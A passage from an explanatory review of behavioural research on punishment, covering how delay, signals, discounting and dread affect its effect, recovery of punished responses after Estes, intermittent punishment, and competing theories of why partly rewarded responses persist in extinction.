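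The order of shock and food can also reverse the usual effect of delay. An immediate shock delivered before the food has sometimes suppressed responding less than a delayed shock delivered after it. This looks like another case of shock signaling food, as with Logan's rats in the alley.

#### Discounting a late cost

An animal may know perfectly well that a shock is coming and give it little weight because it is still some way off. Economists and psychologists call this discounting. James Mazur, who studied pigeons choosing between early and late food, described their choices in the 1980s with a hyperbolic formula that researchers now apply to costs as well:

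present weight = A ÷ (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the consequence, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the individual discounts. For someone with a k of 0.05 per day, a $100 fine due in 30 days has the same weight as a fine of 100 ÷ (1 + 0.05 × 30), or $40, due today. The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The first ten days of delay reduce it by about $33, while the ten days between day 30 and day 40 reduce it by less than $7.

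The same formula predicts that people will break their resolutions. Suppose that this person can gain $50 at once by doing something that will bring the $100 fine a month later. At the moment of choice, the $50 outweighs the fine, which weighs only $40. Two months beforehand, the gain is 60 days away and weighs $12.50, while the fine is 90 days away and weighs about $18. The person will therefore sincerely plan to behave but misbehave when the time comes. The example uses the same k for the gain and the fine, but *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues, 2020) notes that studies consistently find that people discount losses less than gains, and that findings are mixed on whether people discount losses at all.

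Rats also seem to discount delayed food and delayed shock separately. Liley and colleagues also tested their 20 rats on a task in which the larger reward was delayed and came without a shock. Rats that discounted delayed food more steeply did not tend to discount delayed shock more steeply, in either sex, although a sample this small could miss a modest relationship.

These rats probably expected the shock. They moved less during the wait after choosing the shocked lever than after choosing the safe one, and rats often keep still when they expect a shock. However, eating three pellets instead of one may also have kept them in place. If the rats did expect the shock, they chose the larger reward in spite of it, which fits discounting better than a failure to connect the lever with the shock.

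Liley and colleagues later found that the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps weigh rewards against drawbacks, seems to matter for late shocks in particular. When they temporarily silenced it in 12 rats, the rats' choices did not change if the shock was immediate or came within eight seconds. If it came after 16 seconds, the rats chose the shocked lever about 37 percentage points less often than before, as though the late shock mattered more to them. However, they also chose the larger reward about 22 points less often in the block without shock. That difference was not statistically reliable in so small a group, but some of the effect may have come from a weaker preference for the larger reward.

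Discounting alone does not explain Cohen's figures. If the increase in current exactly offsets the effect of the delay, a rise from 0.20 to 0.50 milliamperes at seven seconds implies a k of about 0.21 per second. With the same k, the rats would have needed about 0.80 milliamperes at 14 seconds and 1.40 at 28, but they needed about 0.50 at both. The calculation assumes that the weight of a shock is proportional to its current. This is only roughly true, but the gap at 28 seconds is too wide for the error to matter much. General fear could explain the difference. Above about half a milliampere, the shock may frighten a rat enough to slow it down no matter how late it comes, and discounting would then matter only for weaker shocks.

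### What bridges the gap

Fleishman, Tedford and Perkins also shocked another group of rats 24 seconds after they pressed the bar, but gave a signal between the press and the shock. These rats moved away from the preferred bar as much as the rats shocked immediately, so the signal removed the whole effect of delay. A fourth group, which had experienced 40 pairings of signal and shock before the test, moved away no more than the group without this preparation, perhaps because the signal alone was already enough.

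A signal could work by marking the response so that the rat remembers it when the shock arrives. It could also become unpleasant itself, because a shock always follows it. The signal would then be a conditioned punisher, which punishes the rat soon after it presses even though the shock comes later. The second explanation is simpler, but the result fits both.

In their 2019 choice task, Liley and colleagues turned on a light above the lever as soon as a rat chose the shocked option and left it on until the shock came. Over ten more days of testing, the light significantly reduced the rats' shift toward the shocked lever in both males and females. About a month of earlier practice with the delays but without the light had not produced this reduction.

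Signals matter for people too. In 1975, Trenholme and Baron studied college students whose responses led to a loss of rewards, either immediately or after a delay. Delay made the loss less effective, as it does in animals. The effect of delay disappeared when a signal connected the response with the later loss, or when an instruction explained the connection. An instruction can work before anyone has lost anything, whereas a rat has to experience a signal and a shock together before the signal means something to it.

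Moffitt describes older studies in which telling children clearly that punishment was certain to follow made late punishment more effective. Justin Aronfreed, a psychologist who ran many experiments on punishment with children, thought that language allowed a child to link an act with a later consequence. On his account, an adult who punishes late should describe the act first, so the child has it in mind when the punishment comes. Moffitt suggested that a police officer or a judge might do the same for a young offender.

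She supported the suggestion with a 1981 study, in which she and three colleagues found that juveniles who went on to commit more crimes had lower scores on verbal intelligence tests than juveniles who offended once. One possible reason is that the juveniles with better verbal skills connected their punishment with their offense more easily. There are many other possible explanations, since verbal scores are also related to schooling, family income and much else that affects crime.

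#### Bringing the act back

An adult can also replay a recording of the act just before punishing it. Meindl and Casey (2012) reviewed ways to strengthen delayed punishment in *Increasing the suppressive effect of delayed punishers* and suggested how each might help. In 1985 Rolider and Van Houten recorded a ten-year-old boy's tantrums on audio tape. Several hours later, an adult played him the tape and immediately afterward made him keep still for 20 seconds. His tantrums dropped at once in three public places. Although the punishment came hours after the tantrum, it came almost immediately after the sound of it.

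Three years later, the same two researchers used physical movement instead of sound. According to Behaviorist Book Club's *Recreating the scene*, a brief secondhand summary, they worked with two children with autism and developmental delay who hit themselves or other people, in a setting where staff could not intervene in time. After an episode, staff made the child repeat the whole sequence of movements before the delayed punishment. Both studies are very small, and in both the reminder may have been part of the punishment, since listening to one's own tantrum may be embarrassing and being made to repeat one's movements is tiring.

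Moffitt describes therapists who had clients imagine the consequences of an act before they committed it. In one case from 1975, a client who stole compulsively learned to imagine being caught and disgraced whenever he felt the urge to steal. His thefts fell by 90 percent over the following ten months. The imagined disgrace came before the theft, whereas a court can punish only afterward. But a client who asks for help with stealing already wants to stop, and a case report has no comparison group to show how much he would have improved anyway.

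Young children may need less help connecting a delayed punishment to their behavior than the animal results suggest. In *Effects of delayed time-out on problem behavior of preschool children*, Slocum, Vollmer and Donaldson (2019) studied four preschoolers who hit others, broke things or ignored rules. The punishment was time-out, a short break from play or attention. Problem behavior fell in every child who received delayed time-out, and in three of the four it stayed low when the time-out came 90 to 120 seconds late. A delay that long would normally prevent a rat from making the connection. The result is encouraging for teachers who cannot leave the rest of the class to deal with one child at once, although it comes from only four children.

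### When waiting is part of the punishment

Many people prefer to get an unpleasant event over with, although discounting implies that they should prefer to have it later. Someone who needs a tooth out may ask for the first appointment because the days of waiting are unpleasant too. In 1987, the economist George Loewenstein proposed a theory in which people feel some of the pleasure or pain of an event before it happens, so delaying a punishment can make it worse.

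If dread outweighs discounting, late punishment should deter more than early punishment, which is the reverse of the delay gradient. Evidence on preferences is mixed. In *Discounting of Future Rewards and Punishments in Rats*, Zech, Schäble and Kalenscher (2022) note that some researchers have found that people and animals prefer an early painful shock to a late one, while others have found the opposite. In *Dreading delayed punishment*, Jaynes and Wilson (2022) asked young adults about hypothetical punishments that varied in kind, severity and timing. The respondents strongly and consistently preferred immediate punishment, though less clearly for financial punishments, perhaps because a pending fine is easier to put out of mind than a pending jail term.

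Buckenmaier and colleagues tested how timing affects behavior itself. They had 296 people play 28 rounds of a card game in a Harvard University laboratory. In each round, a player guessed which of 32 cards the computer had drawn, earning $1 for a correct guess and 40 cents for a wrong one. In four rounds, players could cheat by looking at the card. Those who did had a 25 percent chance of being caught by an investigation. Anyone caught paid a $1 fine, missed a round and had to wait for a minute. Cheating could also reduce a donation to a medical charity, so that it would feel wrong and not merely like a gamble.

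Cheating still paid on average. An honest guess earned about 42 cents and a cheat about 65 cents, after allowing for the chance of being caught. Players knew the chance and the penalty from the start. The experimenters varied only when the players learned the result of the investigation and when the penalty came:

| Result of the investigation | Penalty | Cheating (share of opportunities) |
|---|---|---|
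| same round | next round | 38.2% |
| same round | three rounds after cheating | 53.2% |
| two rounds after cheating | three rounds after cheating | 50.4% |
| two rounds after cheating | five rounds after cheating | 37.5% |

Moving the penalty from the next round to the third made cheating more common, as the delay gradient would predict. Moving it to the fifth round, and also delaying the result of the investigation, brought cheating back to its original level. Neither theory predicts this, because discounting implies that cheating should rise steadily with delay, and dread, if strong enough, implies that it should fall steadily.

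Buckenmaier and colleagues suggested that late punishment deters when people also dread an uncertain outcome. The table gives this explanation only limited support. Players in the third group waited in uncertainty as long as players in the fourth, yet they cheated about as often as players in the second group, who had no uncertainty. The second group cheated most, even though its players, like those in the fourth, waited two rounds for a penalty they knew was coming. So the explanation works only if the two waits together produce a dread that neither produces alone. That is possible, but an experiment would have to measure how players felt to show it.

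The differences are also modest for such a surprising finding. In simple comparisons, the first and fourth groups cheated significantly less than the second (p = 0.03 and 0.02), but not significantly less than the third. Controlling for the players' sex, age and earlier choices strengthened the contrast with the second group. The longest delay was only minutes, because a whole session took about 45 minutes and all the players received their money at the end. A fine that reduces a payment due half an hour later is hardly comparable to a fine delayed by the courts.

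Among players in the study who had cheated before, those who paid a penalty after their last cheat were more likely to cheat again than those who got away with it. The researchers think the penalized players were trying to win back what they had lost. By the behavioral definition, the fine did not punish these players, and any deterrence in the game came from the announced threat. This limits what we can infer from the experiment about the animal gradients, because rats get no announcement and have to learn from the shocks themselves.

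Outside the laboratory, it is hard to change the timing of punishment without changing something else. In 2004, Judge Steven Alm started a program in Hawaii for offenders on probation. Those who failed a drug test or missed an appointment went to jail promptly, typically for several days. Buckenmaier and colleagues report that a first pilot reduced drug use, crime and imprisonment and saved about $6,000 per participant per year, but that other researchers have since disputed how well the program works. The program also punished every violation it detected, so even if it clearly worked, it would be unclear how much of the effect came from the speed of the punishment and how much from its certainty.

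## Does the behavior return when punishment stops?

The Hawaii program could jail people for failed drug tests only while they were on probation, so its lasting value depends on what they did afterward. Skinner would have expected many of them to relapse, since he held that punishment does not work in the long run. Psychologists call the return of a suppressed response recovery, and it can happen while the punishment continues or after it ends. After punishment ends, the response can also overshoot, meaning the animal responds more than animals that were never punished.

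### Estes's rats

The classic evidence for recovery comes from William Estes, who published his experiments in 1944. He used electric shock, a stronger punisher than Thorndike's or Skinner's. Shock reliably suppressed pressing, and stronger shock or a longer period of punishment made the suppression deeper and longer-lasting. At first he thought punishment might simply weaken a response, as reward strengthens it. *Outline of a Theory of Punishment* (Estes, 1967) describes the results that changed his mind.

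In one experiment, Estes trained rats to press a bar for food on a four-minute fixed-interval schedule, two groups for one hour and a third for five hours. He then stopped the food for all of them. During the first 40 minutes without food, he punished every press by the five-hour group and by one of the one-hour groups with a shock. The other one-hour group, the control, received no shock. On each of the next four days, all the rats spent an hour in the box with neither food nor shock.

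The control rats pressed less from one day to the next, while the shocked rats pressed more once the shocks ended. Shocked rats with one hour of training returned to the control group's level, and those with five hours rose above it. The five-hour rats had trained five times as long as the control group, so they might have pressed more even without any shock. The one-hour rats' return to the control level is better evidence of recovery, because they had the same training as the control group.

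Estes concluded that punishment must involve some process separate from extinction, with its own time course, because if shock had only sped up extinction, the shocked rats would have pressed less and less after it ended. He thought that process was fear. In 1941 he and Skinner had found that a signal that regularly comes before a shock makes a rat stop pressing for food, even though pressing has nothing to do with the shock. In a punishment experiment, the sight of the bar and the box could act as that signal.

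This explanation implies that a rat should recover faster if it first spends time in the box without being able to press. Estes tested this with two groups of rats trained to press a lever for food. He stopped the food and shocked the rats for every press for ten minutes. He then removed the levers and put one group back in the boxes for two one-hour periods, while the other group stayed out. When he returned the levers, the rats that had been put back recovered much faster over six hours of testing. Much of the effect of punishment can thus wear off without the animal making the punished response again.

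### Shock as a sign that food has stopped

In 1966, Azrin and Holz proposed a different explanation. In Estes's procedure, the shock began when the food stopped. The rats had only ever earned food without shock, so the shock was a reliable sign that pressing would no longer bring food. When the shock ended, conditions again resembled those in which pressing had produced food, and the rats may have pressed more because they expected food.

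Estes had considered a related idea, that the end of shock makes the situation more like the one in which the rat learned to press. He rejected it because a stronger shock changes the situation more, so removing it should produce more recovery. In fact, it produces less. This objection isn't decisive against Azrin and Holz, because strong shock may also leave more fear, which could hide any effect of the signal.

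Rats can adjust to shock without any other signal. Dinsmoor (1952), in *A discrimination based on punishment*, trained 12 rats to press for occasional food and then shocked every press during alternate five-minute periods. For eight of the rats, a light showed when it was safe to press. The other four had no light but still pressed at different rates in the safe and punished periods, which Dinsmoor had not expected. Their only way to find out that a safe period had begun was to press and receive no shock. However, fear that faded within a few minutes of the last shock would produce the same pattern.

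Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2022), in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, tested the signal explanation by separating the start of shock from the end of food. Three groups of rats pressed for food and then went through three phases without food. The groups differed only in when their presses brought shock:

| Group | With food | Without food, phase 1 | Without food, phase 2 | Without food, phase 3 |
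|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock added late | no shock | shock | no shock | no shock |
| Shock kept on | shock | shock | no shock | no shock |
| Shock interrupted | shock | no shock | shock | no shock |

The "added late" group repeated Estes's arrangement. The "kept on" rats had received food and shock together from the start, so shock could not signal that food had stopped, and its removal could not signal that food was back. The "interrupted" group provided a sharper test because these rats had received shock only when food was available. The return of shock should have made them press more if they treated it as a signal for food, and less if it was simply unpleasant.

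Shahan and colleagues found some evidence of a signal in the group that repeated Estes's arrangement. They attributed every other change in pressing to the start or end of something unpleasant. Azrin and Holz were therefore probably right that part of Estes's result came from his procedure. But punished behavior can also recover simply because the punishment has stopped.

### Recovery while punishment continues

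Mild punishment can lose its effect on response rate even while it continues. In *Recovery of responses during mild punishment* (Rachlin, 1966), pigeons pecked for food under two alternating conditions, and pecks produced a mild shock in only one of them. The birds eventually pecked as fast in the shocked condition as in the other.

The shock affected pecking again once the food stopped, so the birds had not become indifferent to it. When Rachlin kept the shock in place during extinction, pecking died out faster in the shocked condition than in the unshocked one. When he removed the shock at the same time as the food, pecking lasted longer in the condition that had previously brought shock. Perhaps the food, while it was available, had outweighed the mild shock. Under the behavioral definition, the same shock stopped being a punisher when pecking recovered and became one again in extinction.

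This kind of recovery occurs with mild punishment. According to Estes, if the shock is strong enough, responding does not recover as long as the punishment continues. Solomon notes that animals adapt to punishment, so a shock that starts weak and slowly grows tends to suppress responding less than one that is strong from the beginning.

### When suppression lasts

The effect of punishment was temporary in only one of Solomon's four outcomes, in which responding dropped and then fully recovered. Stronger shock caused a lasting reduction in responding or stopped it completely.

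*Punishment Inhibits an Instrumental Response in Hooded Rats* (*Science*, 1962) reports a clear case of lasting suppression. Rats that had gone 23 hours without food stopped pressing a bar for food after punishment, and they still did not press two weeks later. When the experimenters extended the food deprivation to 47 and then 71 hours, only one of four rats started pressing again. The sample is small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that punishment always wears off.

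Complete suppression may last partly because it keeps the animal from learning that the danger has passed. A rat that still presses occasionally soon finds that presses no longer bring shock. A rat that never presses doesn't find out. Estes built this idea into the theory he proposed in 1967. For experiments in which each trial lasts until the animal responds, such as runs down an alley, he calculated the chance of a response in extinction as

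chance of responding = chance without punishment × (1 − a)

where a is the strength of the animal's expectation of shock, from 0 to 1. Suppose that the food has stopped and that a rat without punishment would have a 0.6 chance of responding when the shocks end. If a is 0.9 at that point, the punished rat's chance is 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. Some trials later, the unpunished rat's chance has fallen to 0.3 because there is still no food. If a has fallen to 0.2, the punished rat's chance is now 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. Its responding has quadrupled, although its underlying tendency to respond has halved. A stronger shock raises a and so delays the recovery.

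In this version, the punished rat can catch up with the unpunished rat but never overtake it, because 1 − a is never more than 1. The outcome can be different in a box where the rat may press at any time. A frightened rat may go a long time without pressing, and neither its expectation of shock nor its expectation of food fades while it isn't testing them. Meanwhile, the unpunished rat presses many times without getting food. When the punished rat starts pressing again, it may therefore press more than the unpunished rat for a while. After very strong shock, it may start too late for this overshoot to appear. Estes derived these patterns from computer runs with groups of 100 simulated subjects, so they are predictions, not results from animals.

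The theory seems to conflict with Estes's earlier finding that rats recovered faster after spending time in a box without a lever, because those rats had not pressed the lever during that time. Estes replied that a rat in such a box can lose its fear of the box and of the area around the lever, but not its fear of pressing the lever.

#### Another way to get the reward

Lasting suppression does not always require intense punishment. Solomon observed that most experiments with temporary effects gave the animal no other way to get its food, so the animal had to risk the shock or go hungry. In a 1943 experiment, Whiting and Mowrer rewarded animals for taking one route to food and then punished them for taking it. When the animals stopped using that route, the experimenters opened a new one that also led to food. The animals did not go back to the old route.

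Solomon also described preliminary observations of puppies raised in his laboratory. The puppies were swatted with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets. When horsemeat was later the only food available, they starved themselves rather than eat it. The swat was mild compared with the shocks in other experiments, but these observations were informal, and animals may react differently to punishment for eating than to punishment for pressing a lever. Solomon reports that moderate shock during meals can permanently suppress eating in cats and dogs.

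### Does occasional punishment last longer?

Punishment is weak if it reduces behavior only a little, and transient if the reduction soon disappears. The delayed shocks that Azrin studied had a strong effect at first, but it was transient. Intermittent punishment might have a weak but lasting effect, because some responses already go unpunished, so one safe response is not the clear sign of change that it would be after continuous punishment.

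Responses usually last longer in extinction if only some of them earned food. Estes predicted in 1967 that intermittent shock would similarly make the expectation of shock fade more slowly and so delay recovery. He offered no experiment of his own to support this, and in both of the 1944 experiments described above he had shocked every press.

#### Fear of a noise

Hilton (1967), in *Partial Reinforcement of a Conditioned Emotional Response*, tested the same idea with fear instead of punishment. Hungry rats pressed a bar for food. At times they heard a noise, followed by a shock regardless of what they did. Rats that fear the noise stop pressing while it lasts, and Hilton measured this with a suppression ratio that compared pressing during the noise with pressing just before it.

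In his main experiment, all 32 rats first heard four noises that each ended in shock. After that, half the rats received 14 more noises, each with a shock. The other half received 28, of which an irregular half ended in shock. Every rat therefore received 18 shocks. Hilton also varied the length of the noise, and for half the rats he removed the bar during this training, so that no press could happen to come just before a shock. He then played the noise without shock until a rat pressed at least two-thirds as fast during the noise as before it, twice in a row. The table shows the average number of noises this took, with four rats in each group:

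| Length of noise | Bar during training | Shock after every noise | Shock after half the noises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | removed | 21 | 66 |
| 3 minutes | present | 54 | 59 |
| 30 seconds | removed | 68 | 98 |
| 30 seconds | present | 87 | 117 |

Intermittent shock made the fear last longer in all four comparisons, by about half on average. The difference was largest with the long noise and no bar, where every rat in the intermittent group took longer than every rat in the other group. It was small with the long noise and the bar present.

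Hilton had trouble producing the effect before this experiment. One early attempt gave only slight signs of it, another gave a small effect with 16 rats per group, and a third gave none. In another early experiment with weaker shock, rats that received shock after only half the noises learned little or no fear. With stronger shock, they learned to fear the noise about as quickly as the others, although some of the fear later wore off during training.

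In two later experiments, he found that a long run of noises without shock early in the intermittent training made the fear last even longer. He also found that extra training with shock after every noise, given before the intermittent training, eliminated the difference. If punishment worked the same way, punishing every response for a long time before switching to occasional punishment would eliminate the extra persistence.

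Hilton reported that other researchers' results were mixed. Wagner, Siegel and Fein found that intermittent shock made fear last longer only if the rats could press the bar during training, which is the opposite of Hilton's pattern. They suspected that the effect came from accidental links between pressing and shock. But their continuously shocked rats had received twice as many shocks as the others, and their procedure differed from Hilton's in several other ways. In a 1964 experiment on goldfish, intermittent shock made fear disappear sooner.

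An unpublished 1957 experiment by Geller and three colleagues is the clearest case of weak but lasting suppression. Rats shocked after a quarter of the signals learned more slowly than rats shocked after every signal and never suppressed their pressing as much, but their suppression lasted longer once the shocks stopped. Hilton had no data on how fast the rats pressed between signals, which the different numbers of shocks might have changed.

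Findings about fear of a noise apply only partly to punishment. Hilton's rats heard the noise whether or not they pressed, so they kept getting evidence that it no longer brought shock. A punished rat can learn that pressing no longer brings shock only by pressing. If it has stopped pressing altogether, how often its earlier presses brought shock makes little difference to whether the behavior returns.

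#### A direct comparison

*Effectiveness of fixed ratio punishment and durability of its effects* (Storms and Boroczi, 1966) compared occasional and continuous punishment. Rats pressed a bar for food on a fixed-interval schedule and received a 0.6-milliampere shock after every press or after every second, fourth or eighth press. The shock lasted 0.25, 0.5 or 1 second. Every rat eventually stopped pressing. When Storms and Boroczi tested the rats again two weeks later, some resumed pressing, but others did not, including several of those that had received shock least often.

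Every rat had stopped pressing before the two-week break, so the groups began the later test equally suppressed. This makes the experiment a fairer test of how long the effect lasts than comparing animals that had slowed by different amounts. It shows that the effect of occasional punishment sometimes lasted at least two weeks, but not that it lasted longer than the effect of continuous punishment. Occasional punishment was less effective than continuous punishment only when the shocks were short, so longer shocks made up for punishing fewer presses.

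## Why do responses persist after occasional reward or punishment?

Responses usually last longer in extinction when only some of them have earned food, which psychologists call the partial reinforcement extinction effect. Estes therefore expected fear to fade slowly after occasional shock. An animal that works for food and takes an occasional shock may also learn to keep responding despite the shocks, and may then continue when every response brings one. In that case, occasional punishment would suppress responding weakly and also make later punishment less effective.

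The psychologist Lloyd Humphreys reported the effect in 1939, in people learning to blink at a light that came before a puff of air. Once the puffs stopped, people who had felt one after only half of the lights kept blinking at the light for longer than people who had felt one every time. In 1945 Mowrer and Jones found the same thing in rats that pressed a bar for food. Each group of rats had to press a different number of times for a pellet. The table shows roughly how many times the rats pressed after the food stopped, and the last column converts those presses into the pellets they would have earned in training.

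| Presses per pellet in training | Presses after the food stopped | Pellets missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 128 |
| 2 | 188 | 94 |
| 3 | 215 | 72 |
| 4 | 272 | 68 |

The university textbook chapter *Resistance to Extinction* credits Mowrer and Jones with the idea that extinction means learning to distinguish the present situation, where responses go unrewarded, from the earlier one. A rat that has always had to press a lever four times for a pellet is used to unrewarded presses, so a few more are no sign that anything has changed.

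### What a simple learning model predicts

The effect is puzzling because most theories of learning hold that reward strengthens a response, and a response that earned more rewards ought to be harder to extinguish. An error-correction model makes the problem exact. It keeps one number for the strength of a response and moves that number part of the way toward each outcome:

new strength = old strength + 0.1 × (outcome − old strength)

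The outcome is 1 when food comes and 0 when it doesn't. The learning rate is 0.1, so each trial moves the response's strength a tenth of the way toward the outcome. If every response earns food, the strength climbs to 1. If a random half of them do, it settles around 0.5. In extinction every outcome is 0, so the response keeps 90 percent of its strength from one trial to the next. A response with a strength of 1 falls to 0.05 after about 29 unrewarded trials, and one with a strength of 0.5 gets there after about 22.

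The model therefore predicts that the partly rewarded response will disappear first, which is the opposite of what animals do. Changing the learning rate doesn't help, because both responses lose the same share of their strength on each trial and the partly rewarded one always starts lower. Animals must learn something during partial reward that a single number for response strength doesn't capture.

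### Running through frustration

Abram Amsel proposed in the 1950s that responses persist because animals learn to cope with frustration, the unpleasant emotion caused by the absence of an expected reward. A rat that finds food at the end of a runway on half of its runs first learns to expect food. An empty goal box then frustrates it, and because this keeps happening in the same place, the runway begins to frustrate the rat before it reaches the box. This anticipatory frustration makes the rat less inclined to run. But it often runs anyway and finds food, so it learns that food can follow the feeling, and the feeling becomes a cue to keep running.

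In extinction, every rat becomes frustrated, but rats with a history of partial reward, unlike rats that always found food, have learned to run while frustrated. In *Frustrative nonreward*, a review of a century of research on this emotion, Green, Leibenluft and colleagues (2026) compare this learning to an experiment by Pavlov. He repeatedly shocked a dog's leg just before feeding it, until the shock made the dog salivate instead of pulling its leg away. Psychologists call this counterconditioning, because a signal for something bad comes to prompt the response to something good.

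There is decent evidence that missing a reward has an emotional effect. In a 1952 experiment, Amsel and Roussel had rats run through two runways in a row, with food at the end of each. The rats ran the second runway faster when the first goal box was empty. Critics replied that rats may simply be less eager just after eating. A later experiment suggests that both explanations are partly right. As the interval between the food or its omission and the test grew from 2 to 20 seconds, rats responded less after missing food and more after eating it.

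The anti-anxiety drug chlordiazepoxide also abolished the partial reinforcement extinction effect in a runway, which would be odd if the effect came only from noticing a change. Persistence can also carry over to new situations. Green and colleagues describe rats that received partial reward in one apparatus, then learned a different response for continuous reward in another apparatus and motivational state. These rats persisted longer in extinction than rats without the earlier partial reward. Both groups had just had continuous reward, so the change to no reward should have been equally obvious to both.

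Recent work on the brain is consistent with Amsel's account. Most dopamine neurons, which help animals learn from reward, fire less when an expected reward fails to come. In rats that repeated a sequence of actions for an uncertain reward, researchers found another set of dopamine neurons that fired more. Stimulating the connections of dopamine neurons to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, whenever the reward failed to come made the rats keep pursuing it after extinction. The experiment shows that a signal when an expected reward is missing can prolong a behavior, but not that the rats were frustrated.

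### Remembering the last trial

E. J. Capaldi's sequential theory, published in 1966, gives a similar explanation without appealing to emotion. A rat that finds nothing at the end of one run remembers this when it starts the next. If the next run brings food, the memory of finding nothing becomes a signal for food. In extinction, a rat with this history starts every run with a memory that has often preceded food. A rat that always found food has never run with that memory, so extinction is unfamiliar to it.

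This makes the order of the trials important. Suppose two rats each make six runs a day and find food on three, one rat on the first three runs and the other on the last three. Within the day, only the second rat finds food after unrewarded runs, and it has had three of them in a row. On Capaldi's theory, it should persist much longer than the first rat, though both have had 50 percent reward. If only the frequency of reward mattered, there should be no difference.

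Capaldi and two colleagues tested the theory in 1963 by placing rats directly in a goal box with food between an unrewarded run and the next rewarded one, so that the rats would start the next run remembering food. As the theory predicts, this reduced persistence in extinction, although the rats still went unrewarded as often. *Avian Emotions*, a review of fear and frustration in birds, notes that such carry-over is most likely when trials are seconds or minutes apart, since the animal may still have a trace of the last reward.

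*Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect* (Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell, 2024) explains why a 1999 experiment by Robert Rescorla is a problem for both Amsel's and Capaldi's theories. Rescorla trained each pigeon with some cues that always led to food and others that sometimes did, mixed together in the same session. A bird therefore often missed food on an unreliable cue and then got food on a reliable one. If it learned to respond while frustrated, or while remembering a missed reward, this should have helped it persist with both kinds of cue. But responding to the unreliable cues still lasted longer after food stopped. Several experiments with rats have since given the same result.

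Amsel's defenders could answer that anticipatory frustration attaches to a particular cue and not to the whole session. That would explain Rescorla's results with pigeons, but it makes the transfer to a new apparatus and a new response harder to explain.

### Noticing that reward has stopped

C. R. Gallistel and John Gibbon offered a different explanation in 2000. In their theory, an animal estimates how often reward comes and stops responding when the current rate is clearly lower than the rate it is used to. Suppose it gives up after missing five expected rewards. That takes five trials if a cue has always brought food, and ten if the cue brought food half the time. *Affective–associative two-process theory*, which proposes its own model, describes this as explaining persistence by the number of expected rewards that fail to arrive.

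On this rule, the last column of Mowrer and Jones's table should be the same for every group, but it falls by almost half from top to bottom. Later experiments with rats fit the rule better. Rats fed on a third of the trials took about three times as many trials to begin slowing in extinction as rats fed on every trial, and rats fed on a fifth took about five times as many. Gallistel and Gibbon would predict these figures, but they would also be expected if the rats kept no track of time and only learned how many trials it usually takes to get food.

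Experimenters can separate the effects of the share of rewarded trials and the rate of reward by changing one while holding the other constant. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb, in *The partial reinforcement extinction effect depends on learning*, compared rats that received one pellet on every trial with rats that received two. The two-pellet rats had twice the rate of reward, but the speed of extinction did not reliably differ. Other experiments matched the rate by using cues of different lengths. For example, a 20-second cue that always brings food and a ten-second cue that brings food half the time both yield one reward per 20 seconds of cue. In two experiments of this kind, reported in *Separation of time-based and trial-based accounts of the partial reinforcement extinction effect*, Bouton, Woods and Todd found that rats still responded for longer to the partly rewarded cue. This is strong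 evidence that rats count trials in some sense and don't simply track food per second.

Mice may be different. Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025), in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, also matched the rate of reward and found that the share of rewarded trials made no difference to how fast mice stopped searching for food during extinction. The mice had still learned the share, as they searched more just after the end of a cue that had always brought food than after one that had brought it half the time.

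In *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory*, Cazares did not find the effect in mice that had learned to fear a tone. Either all the tones ended in shock or only some did, usually half and in one case a tenth. Changing the length of the tone, the number of trials and the strength of the shock (0.75 or 0.3 milliamperes) did not produce a lasting difference in extinction. Cazares notes that studies of fear in people consistently show the effect, while earlier studies in rodents gave mixed results, with Hilton's among those that found it. Sanderson and Cazares used the same inbred strain of mice, so their results may reflect that strain rather than mice in general.

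*Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, a thesis from the University of Sydney, complicates both explanations. It reports that partly rewarded responding lasted longer even when food continued at a much lower rate instead of stopping, and presents this as evidence that animals learn both what a trial usually brings and how long food usually takes to arrive. The thesis also tested the idea that partial reward makes responding persist because it resembles no reward. Earlier experience without food did not affect how fast animals learned under partial reward compared with continuous reward, although it should have if resemblance fully explained the persistence.

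Error-correction models can reproduce greater persistence after partial reward if they include a way to detect a change in the situation. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes a learning program by Redish and colleagues that used the time since its last reward to determine whether it was still in the training situation. Partial reward made long gaps without reward normal, so the program took longer to classify extinction as a new situation. In such a model, a weaker response can last longer because persistence depends on when the learner detects the change.

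### Learning not to respond

Seitz and colleagues suggest instead that an animal has two separate tendencies, one to respond and one not to respond. In their model, each rewarded response increases the tendency to respond by 2 percent of the distance to its maximum, and each unrewarded response increases the tendency not to respond by 0.15 percent of the distance to its maximum. Partial reward therefore increases both. A partly rewarded response starts extinction with already some tendency not to respond, so that tendency grows in smaller steps than it does for a response that was always rewarded.

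One experiment used pigeons that pecked a key when a colored rectangle was on the screen. Two of the colors brought food on a quarter of trials. For one of these, the experimenters removed the key on every unrewarded trial, so the birds could not peck without reward and learn not to. Extinction was about as fast for this color as for one that had always brought food, but it was slower for the other partly rewarded color. Amsel's and Capaldi's theories both predict no difference between the two partly rewarded colors, because the birds missed food equally often with each.

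This is a clever test, but it used only four pigeons, and the experimenters acknowledge that the effect was largely due to bursts of pecking when the food stopped. On the first day of extinction, the birds pecked much more than before at the color that had always brought food and at the one with the missing key. The experimenters expressed later pecking as a share of pecking on that first day, so a burst made the later decline look steeper. They recommend procedures that would avoid these bursts.

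The smaller steps in the model also do not fully explain the slower decline. If the tendency to respond has reached its maximum of 1, the net strength is 1 minus the inhibition, and each unrewarded response removes the same share of what is left. A response that starts weaker therefore loses less in absolute terms but declines in the same proportion. The slower proportional decline in the simulation probably occurs because the simulated birds learn only from the responses they make. They respond less to the partly rewarded color, so they learn less from each trial.

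### How should persistence be measured?

Researchers have long disputed how to measure the decline in responding. John Nevin argued that what looks like greater persistence after partial reward is often just a higher starting rate. Suppose that one rat earned food for every press and pressed 20 times a minute, partly because it kept stopping to eat. Another earned food for only some presses and pressed 60 times a minute. Half an hour into extinction, they press 10 and 24 times a minute. The partly rewarded rat is still pressing more than twice as fast, but it has lost 60 percent of its rate, while the other has lost 50 percent. Whether partial reward made pressing more persistent depends on whether one compares the current rates or the proportions lost.

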